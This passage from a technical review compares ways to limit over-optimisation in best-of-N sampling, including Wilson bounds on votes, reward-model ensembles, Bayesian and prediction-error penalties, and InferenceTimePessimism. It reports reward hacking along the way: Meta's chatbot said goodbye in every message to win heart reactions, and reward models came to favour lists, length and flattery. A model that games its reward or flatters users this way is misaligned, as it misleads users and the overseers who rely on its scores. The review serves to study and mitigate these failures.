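|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
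| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. They are less conclusive about whether the square root belongs in the formula. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M, but for the smallest, a statistical test found no clear difference between them.

In a second set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, as if one person had voted on each pair. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The peak reward still grew roughly with √(log M), but R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, below the 0.97 to 0.99 in the paper's abstract. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted very slightly better than √(log M). The Bradley–Terry model reverses close comparisons more often than clear ones, so the result does not show that a proxy could tolerate the same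 share of errors on clear comparisons.

#### Choosing N when votes are few

If p is 0.01, the theoretical limit on the gain is 2.5σ with 1,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. A thousandfold increase in votes less than doubles the limit, so a small dataset can provide a large part of the available gain if it has enough comparisons to train a useful reward model.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K roughly in line with log(pM). Since KL is about log N − 1 for best-of-N, N should grow at most in proportion to M. The proof that a good rule exists supports slower growth, in proportion to √M. Suppose tests show that N = 200 works best with 100,000 comparisons. With 10,000 similar comparisons, the two rates would give an N of about 20 or 63, so a developer could start between those values and test again.

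This is only a rough guide. The experiments test how the height of the peak depends on M, but the published fits do not test which N produces the peak. The researchers could find the peak because they had the gold reward, which a developer with human votes does not have. They list tests with human preferences as future work.

### Using vote counts in training

A developer could use a lower bound on votes before training the reward model, when deciding how much to learn from each pair. Write L for the Wilson lower bound on the share of voters who chose the more popular response. There are three main ways to use it:

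- **Filtering.** Keep a pair only if L is above 0.5.
- **Weighting.** Give pairs with a higher L more influence on training.
- **Shifting the label.** Train the model to predict a more cautious probability than the raw proportion.

*MultiView-Bench* (2026) has a weighting formula that could be adapted. The benchmark uses the Wilson lower bound, L, to weight votes among a model's repeated answers to three-option questions. The weight is zero if L is no higher than chance and rises to 1 as L approaches 1. With two options, the simplest version is 2L − 1, or zero if that is negative.

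The table compares these methods at z = 1.96. The last column gives the posterior mean under a Beta(1, 1) prior, which could serve as a cautious label.

| Votes for the more popular response | L | Keep the pair? | Weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 0.44 | No | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4/4 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 10/10 | 0.72 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 7/10 | 0.40 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| 60/100 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.004 | 0.60 |
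| 88/100 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Using the lower confidence bound as the training label would give a response that won all three votes a label of 0.44, so the reward model would learn to score the response that nobody chose higher. Raising such labels to 0.5 would teach the model to score the two responses equally. The posterior mean avoids both problems, so it is a better label.

Weighting by the bound also wastes information. A vote of 60 to 40 is good evidence that two responses are close in quality, but its weight is almost zero. The usual training objective already uses vote counts better. If X of n voters choose response a, and the model predicts a probability P for that choice, counting every vote as a separate example gives the loss

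−X log P − (n − X) log(1 − P)

This equals n times the loss for a single example with label X/n. A pair with 100 votes therefore has ten times the weight of a pair with ten, and the model learns that a 60 to 40 vote means a small difference between the responses. If votes on the same pair are correlated, the developer can replace n with the effective sample size. A bound would mainly help when a developer must reduce each pair to a single winner.

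#### Evidence from noisy labels

The literature search found no experiment that filters, weights or shifts a reward model's training labels by a lower bound on votes. The closest method is *VPO* (2024), which turns the scores of two responses into a target probability for preference training. One of its datasets consists of Reddit comments, each scored as upvotes minus downvotes plus one. A comment with 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes therefore has the same score as one with ten upvotes and no downvotes. A developer could not calculate the Wilson bound from these scores, because it depends on both the number of upvotes and the number of downvotes.

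Other methods use the share of votes a response receives but not the total number of votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) estimates a label as the fraction of people who prefer a response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does the same and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. Both would give 3 votes out of 3 the same label as 300 out of 300.

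Several experiments suggest that it helps to reduce the influence of doubtful labels:

- *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference made a reward model worse. Reversing their labels improved it.
- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes removing pairs whose labels disagreed with a separate reward model. Language models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks.
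- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs brought steady gains.

These methods judge labels by a model's predictions or by further checks, so they can remove errors that a vote count would miss, but they can fail when many labels are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) deliberately reversed some labels and trained a network to give unreliable pairs less weight. The network separated reversed from correct labels fairly well when 20% or 30% were reversed, but much less well at 40%. Filtering by a reward model's predictions may also remove correct labels when those predictions are wrong.

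In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), several annotators rated which response in each pair they preferred and by how much. The developers removed the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement among their three most similar ratings, as well as pairs with an average preference close to zero. Like the lower confidence bound, this filtering removes weak evidence, but a close result can be correct because the two responses may be almost equally good. A reward model trained without close pairs may learn to exaggerate small differences.

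Keeping every vote does not fully solve this problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score differences for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when each annotator's label was a separate training example.

Better labels improve selection. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise lowered the gold reward of every training method tested. Filtering also removes data, but this may have little effect. In the model of Aouad and colleagues with p = 0.01, cutting the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 50,000 lowers the theoretical limit on the gain by only about 5%.

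That estimate assumes the remaining pairs are as varied as before. A filter based on vote counts removes pairs that few people have seen, which often include new or unusual responses. The reward model then learns less about these responses, even though best-of-N is likely to find them when N is large. Filtering by the Wilson bound could therefore reduce random error while making extremal errors worse. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

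### Training on heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta used reactions from its chatbot's users to train a language model. Users marked about 0.1% of responses with a heart. Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had one. The rest counted as negative examples, even though users react to very few of the responses they like.

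In an initial test across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. None of those versions had been trained directly to win hearts.

The developers then used best-of-4 sampling to choose responses for further training. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The developers weighted these scores 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. They tested three versions with users, each on at least a million prompts.

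| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user gave no sign of leaving. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The developers traced the cause to the training data, where people often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

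The small N did not prevent over-optimisation. A single best-of-4 choice has a KL divergence of at most 0.64, but the developers trained the model on selected responses over about 10,000 steps. Together, these selections changed the model's behaviour a lot, even though the developers used a penalty to limit how far it moved from the original.

The reward model correctly predicted that these changes would get more hearts, but it could not measure whether the responses were more useful. The thumbs signal in the GPT-4o update had the same limitation. More reactions of the same kind would only have made the link between goodbyes and hearts more certain. For example, if 72,000 messages contain "bye" and 144 of them (0.2%) get a heart, the Wilson lower bound is 0.17%, still well above the average rate of 0.1%.

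Meta's developers limited the problem by giving hearts a lower weight. They also suggest rewarding hearts only for responses that the helpfulness model scores highly, so that the chatbot could still say goodbye when a user is ready to leave.

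## Applying a lower bound to the reward model itself

Best-of-N sampling usually ranks new responses that have no votes, so the Wilson formula has no n to work with. A developer can still give each response a cautious score of the same general form:

cautious score = r(x, y) − λ × u(x, y)

Here r is the reward model's score, u is its estimated uncertainty, and λ plays the role of z. Estimating u is the difficult part. Researchers have estimated it from the disagreement among several reward models, from a probability distribution over one model's weights, and from how much a new response differs from ordinary ones. Another approach keeps the scores unchanged and limits how strongly the sampler can favour any response.

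### Disagreement among several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models for the same task. In the simplest kind, the developer trains one model several times on the same votes, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training data. The models should agree on responses like those in the training data but may disagree on others.

The early studies of this idea date from 2023 and used models far smaller than today's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies them to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

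| Response | Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 7.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| R | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

One member badly overrates Q, so Q beats P on the mean but loses on both cautious scores. All five members overrate R, so R wins on every score.

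Using the lowest score in an ensemble becomes more cautious as members are added. If the members' scores are roughly normal, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below it. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a developer has to choose λ again for each reward model.

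#### Results with best-of-N

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human voters. Each ensemble had five members, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiment. Human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the training labels wrong. They tested best-of-N up to N = 12,500, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts.

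The ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious score led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The cautious scores still helped when each ensemble member had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model that wrote the responses.

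An ensemble can work well if its members make independent mistakes. If each of five members has a 10% chance of overrating any given bad response, all five will overrate it only one time in 100,000. Among 12,500 bad candidates, the chance that at least one is overrated by all five is then only about 12%. Independent mistakes are unlikely, though, when the members share a pretrained model and the same votes.

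#### Shared errors

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences to test how much independence matters. They first had to make the members' scores comparable. Under the Bradley–Terry model only the gaps between scores matter, so each member's scores for a prompt could all be shifted by a different constant, making the lowest score across members meaningless. They prevented this by adding a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

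Researchers pretrained a language model five times from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy on the preference data. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the summary that a single reward model selected beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles ranked summaries by the mean of their members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation of those scores made little difference, so most of the gain probably came from averaging out the members' separate errors, and little from penalising disagreement.

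Eisenstein and colleagues also found five faults that the ensembles did not prevent, because every member rewarded them:

- Answers from a chat assistant turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, compared with roughly half of the assistant's answers after training.
- Summaries became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied longer passages from the original post.
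- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- Those short summaries also left out numbers.

The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

These faults appeared under reinforcement learning, which can move a language model much further from its ordinary responses than best-of-N does. Ensembles did well in the best-of-N tests, which stopped at N = 64. The evidence for using ensembles with best-of-N alone is therefore fairly good, although the only test with a very large N used a simulated voter.

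Adding members would not have corrected R's score in the table. Suppose each member's error is a shared error b plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. Averaging k members reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to σ/√k but leaves b unchanged. Disagreement among the members depends only on σ. For R, b is 4 and σ is about 0.06.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for a language model that maximises reward minus a penalty on KL divergence. As the number of ensemble members, k, grows, the true reward approaches what the developer would get from the average of all possible members, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Any bias in that average remains. They also show that a weaker penalty magnifies reward errors. Overrating a response by 1 makes it about 7 times as likely relative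 to the others with a penalty weight of 0.5, and about 150 times as likely with a weight of 0.2. They did not test ensembles, but they found that best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so the theorem is probably a reasonable guide to best-of-N too.

### A probability distribution over the weights

An ensemble trained on one set of votes can also miss the effect of chance on those votes. In the previous section's example, only 40% of voters preferred a response with an invented quotation, but by chance such responses might win five of the six comparisons in the training data. Every member would then learn from the same six votes. Training each member on a different random sample of the votes would reveal some of this uncertainty, but Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because reward models trained on less data performed worse.

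A Bayesian reward model tracks all the weights that are plausible given the votes. Suppose the model has a single weight w, which it adds to the Bradley–Terry score of any response that contains an invented quotation, and that w has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After five wins out of six, the most probable value of w is 0.83, and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.66. At z = 1.96 the lower bound is −0.47, slightly below the true value of −0.41. Using the lower bound therefore lowers the rank of a new response with an invented quotation, whereas using the most probable value raises it.

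An ensemble would not help here, because this small model has only one best value of w. Training finds it from any seed, so all five members would give 0.83 and show no disagreement.

With 600 comparisons instead of six, the posterior standard deviation would be about 0.08. The allowance thus depends on how many votes involved the feature, and that number can replace n even when nobody has voted on the response itself.

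Large reward models have too many weights to calculate the posterior exactly. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, use the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. Its width depends on how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change. They apply the approximation to a small set of added weights and report that using the resulting uncertainty estimates reduced over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling.

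*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also looks for an uncertainty estimate that works with a single reward model, because ensembles need extra memory and computation even when their members differ only in small added parts. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both this approach and Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method account for the limited number of votes but treat the model's internal features as given. If those features are the same for real and invented quotations, the model can't learn to score them differently, and the allowance for uncertainty won't reveal the problem.

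### Distance from familiar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block estimate uncertainty by measuring how unlike ordinary responses a new response is. The method adds one small network to an existing reward model:

1. Choose an internal layer of the reward model, whose output for each response is a list of numbers, T(x, y). The main experiments used the tenth layer.
2. Have the language model answer a set of ordinary prompts, and train a second network, the predictor P, to reproduce T for those answers.
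3. For each new candidate, calculate the squared prediction error, u(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of r(x, y) − λ × u(x, y).

The predictor should be accurate on responses like those it was trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning uses this prediction error as a "curiosity" bonus, which encourages a system to explore unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues use it as a penalty instead, which they call caution.

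#### Results at N = 512

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. They tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the responses, and the true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N in brackets.

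| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy there fell 1.5 points from its peak, according to Yu and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as rising throughout.

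Their description of λ is also inconsistent. They standardise both the reward and the error, and in their comparison of λ values, λ = 1 means using the penalty alone. This implies a weighted average, (1 − λ) × r − λ × u, instead of the formula in step 4. The appendix gives λ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main GSM8K results closely match the comparison's results for λ = 0.8, which would give the penalty four times the weight of the reward.

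#### What the BigBench-Hard result means

On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at N = 512, so the highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers. If the scores had been unrelated to correctness, accuracy would have been about the same at every N. Adding the penalty raised accuracy, but by less than ignoring the reward model did.

The penalty also favoured correct answers, in addition to correcting for uncertainty. The peak of 17.3% is the highest accuracy at any N, including N = 1, so an unselected response was correct at most 17.3% of the time. Choosing the most familiar-looking response raised accuracy to 22.1%, so familiarity was itself a sign of a correct answer.

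Formatting may be part of the reason. The GSM8K prompts specify a format for the final answer, and Yu and colleagues found that the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that ignored it, while the penalty favoured answers that followed it. They say that most responses to easy problems contain the right answer, but not all present it as instructed. Some of the gain on GSM8K therefore comes from following the format, and a penalty like this might help less when people vote on open-ended answers.

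#### Why the penalty is not a confidence bound

A Wilson lower bound at z = 1.96 should exceed the true approval rate about 2.5% of the time. No similar probability applies to the penalised score, because the prediction error measures differences between internal features, and the method doesn't convert these into differences in reward.

The predictor doesn't use votes either. It learns from the language model's ordinary answers, so its error can be tiny for a kind of response that no voter has judged. A predictor with lower error can even be less useful. Full-sized predictors had about half the error of smaller ones on training responses, but accuracy at the largest N was 78–80% with the full-sized predictors and 81–82% with the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of strange responses, so its error no longer identifies them. Accuracy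 also depends on which features the predictor learns to predict. With λ = 0.8 and N = 512, it was 74.9% for the features of a random network and 81.0% for the reward model's features.

If a developer calibrated λ on responses that already have many votes, so that the penalised score was too high for only 5% of them, about 26 of 512 new candidates would still have scores that are too high. Best-of-N tends to pick one of those. A larger z is needed for the same reason when many responses have votes.

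Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, where a response's features are normally distributed and the true reward depends on only a few of them. The reward model weights these few correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. As N grows, the penalised choice becomes nearly as good as the best candidate, while ordinary best-of-N remains worse by a fixed proportion. However, if the relevant and irrelevant features are independent, ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving with N, so the theorem does not explain a collapse like the one on BigBench-Hard.

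### Limiting the strength of selection

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues calculate how wrong the average score of the selected responses could be, instead of estimating the uncertainty of each response.

#### Coverage

For any selection rule, let ρ(y) be how many times more likely the rule is to return response y than the language model is to write it. The rule's coverage coefficient, C, is the average of ρ² over responses sampled from the model. C equals 1 if the rule doesn't select at all and rises as the rule concentrates on responses the model rarely writes. If the model answers correctly 5% of the time, a rule that always returned one of its correct answers would have a C of 20.

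Let ε be the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses, measured as a root mean square. The average overestimate among selected responses is the average of ρ × (r − true reward) among ordinary ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε√C. Therefore

average true reward ≥ average score − ε√C

This is a lower bound on the quality of a whole selection rule, with ε√C as the allowance.

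For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the allowance is 0.10 at N = 8. At N = 512 it is 0.80, which is most of the reward range, so the bound is nearly useless.

#### Why a large N can fail

The allowance describes the worst case, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can lose this much, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. This can happen when a flaw is rare, as in the previous section's example. If one response in 100 scores 1 but has a true reward of 0, and every other response is scored correctly and below 1, the typical error is only 0.1, yet best-of-500 returns a flawed response 99% of the time.

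A small N has the opposite problem, because the sample may not contain a good response. Huang and colleagues limit the total regret, compared with a rule whose coverage coefficient is C, to roughly

C/N + ε√N

This expression leaves out constants and a logarithm. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, it equals 0.85 at N = 25, 0.24 at N = 250 and 1.0 at N = 10,000. No method can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4, which is about 0.01 here, and best-of-N generally can't get close to that limit even at the best N.

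Purely random errors would not make best-of-N fail in this way, but a developer who knows only the average size of the errors can't tell whether they are purely random.

#### Rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection, which has its own setting, β. It aims for the distribution of responses that maximises

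average score − β × χ²

where χ² is (C − 1)/2, a measure of how far the selected responses are from the ordinary ones. The procedure is:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the cut-off t for which the average of max(r − t, 0)/β is exactly 1.
3. Go through the responses in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(r − t, 0), and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more ordinary response. In some experiments, the researchers used ordinary best-of-N instead.

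The next table shows the chance of returning each of five candidates, ignoring the rare case in step 4.

| Score | β = 0.2 (t = 0.45) | β = 0.05 (t = 0.725) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

A smaller β makes the choice more like ordinary best-of-N.

The method avoids the failure at large N because β limits how much more likely any response can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely. A flaw that appears in one ordinary response in 1,000 can then appear in at most about 1.1% of returned responses, however many candidates the developer draws. If flawed responses always score highest, ordinary best-of-1,000 returns a flawed response 63% of the time.

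With the ideal β, the regret is within a constant factor of the limit that no method can beat. Choosing that β requires ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know. Under the theorem, quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

#### Experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. The table shows results on GSM8K for one language model, Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy compared with an unselected response.

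| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two best. Across three tests with this language model, it did better than best-of-N in 8 of 12 comparisons, but Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they used the best β for each case but kept best-of-N at N = 8,192, a value at which over-optimisation is likely. A developer who can find a good N by testing would probably gain less from the method.

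Huang and colleagues suggest that the small differences may come from scoring answers only as right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already nearly optimal.

### Is pessimism too conservative?

A response can be unusual because it exploits a flaw in the reward model or because it is exceptionally good. A limit on selection treats both cases alike. With β = 0.1, an excellent response that the language model writes once in 1,000 attempts is also returned at most 1.1% of the time. If the reward model correctly gave it the highest score, ordinary best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time.

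Yu and colleagues argue that InferenceTimePessimism is "overly conservative in practice" because it restricts all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to overrate them. Their own penalty uses the reward model's features, so it can in principle distinguish between kinds of unusual responses. But it too is unlikely to favour an excellent answer in an unfamiliar style, and none of their experiments tests this case separately.

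#### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N, described in the previous section, chooses at random but favours high-scoring candidates. Its selection probabilities maximise the average score plus 1/a times the entropy, where a is the selection strength and entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the candidates. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

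They use "calibrated" scores, which spread ordinary responses evenly between 0 and 1, so a response at the 90th percentile scores 0.9. They prove that when selection uses the true reward, the KL divergence is at most

log[N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−a))]

The KL divergence is never more than a. The proof uses only the range of the scores, so the same limit applies to a reward model's scores between 0 and 1. With a = 5, the KL divergence never exceeds 5 however many candidates are drawn, while ordinary best-of-N passes that level at about N = 400. When N is very large, the top-scoring 0.1% of ordinary responses make up only about 0.5% of returned ones.

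Soft best-of-N therefore also limits selection and can miss rare excellent responses, but a developer can adjust its strength gradually. Aminian and colleagues measure the reward model's error with a measure that depends on a. When a is close to zero, this measure is the ordinary mean squared error, but as a grows, it approaches the square of the largest single error. A reward model that is accurate on average but badly wrong about a few responses may therefore be safe to use with weak selection and unsafe with strong selection.

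#### Using repeated answers

*Best-of-Majority* (2025) keeps only the answers that appear often among the N samples, then uses the reward model to choose among them. Suppose that, of 512 attempts at a mathematics problem, 200 give the answer 45 and 150 give 40, while one long, impressive attempt gives the answer 100 and gets the highest score from the reward model. Ordinary best-of-N returns 100, but Best-of-Majority discards it and chooses between 45 and 40.

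The frequency of an answer is a little like a vote count, with the language model's own attempts as the votes. A high score alone is not enough for a rare answer to be chosen. There is a proof that the method's performance does not get worse as N grows. The method works best when different attempts can give exactly the same answer, as in mathematics. Two explanations of why the sky is blue will rarely match word for word, so a developer would first have to decide which explanations count as the same. A mistake that the model makes often also passes the filter easily.

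#### Adjusting caution to the prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts its level of caution for each prompt. It estimates how heavy the upper tail of the reward scores is, meaning how far the highest scores stand out from the rest. It selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy and more like ordinary best-of-N when the tail is light.

If scores follow a standard normal distribution, which has a light tail, the 99th percentile is 2.3 and the 99.9th is 3.1. In a heavy-tailed distribution, those percentiles might be 10 and 32, so the error in a top-scoring response's score can be much larger. This is consistent with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the harm from optimisation depends on how common very large errors are.

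This method addresses the criticism that lower bounds are too cautious, because it is cautious only when the scores suggest a need for it. But a developer can't tell from the scores alone why a tail is heavy. A few excellent responses would produce the same pattern as a few that exploit the reward model, so the developer still needs some votes or correct answers to check the rule.

### Bounds on votes and bounds on models

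The Wilson bound and the methods in this section account for different kinds of error. The table shows what reduces the margin each method leaves for error and what each method can miss.

| Method | What it measures | What reduces the allowance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson lower bound | Luck in who voted on this response | More votes on this response | Biases that voters share |
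| Ensemble | Disagreement between training runs | Closer agreement, even on a wrong score | Errors that all members share |
| Bayesian reward model | Lack of votes on similar features | More votes on similar responses | Differences that the features don't capture |
| Prediction error | Distance from ordinary responses | Training the predictor on similar responses, without votes | Faults that are common in ordinary responses |
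| InferenceTimePessimism | Possible error in the average score of selected responses | Weaker selection or a more accurate reward model | Faults that are common in ordinary responses |

The last two methods protect poorly against common faults. Suppose a language model flatters the user in a third of its ordinary responses and the reward model scores flattery highly. The predictor was trained on many flattering responses, so it gives them no special penalty. A limit that makes responses at most 11 times more likely doesn't help either, because flattery only has to become three times as common to appear in every returned response. That limit can stop a fault from spreading to every returned response only if the fault appears in fewer than one in 11 ordinary responses.

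A developer can use both kinds of bound in sequence. For example, the developer could use a penalised reward model to pick five of 512 new responses, then show those five to readers. If each gets 100 votes, the Wilson bound ranks them in the same order as their share of positive votes, but it also gives a cautious estimate of whether the winner is good enough to use. The new votes can expose a response that the reward model scored too highly because of a strange format that readers dislike, but they won't expose flattery that readers enjoy.
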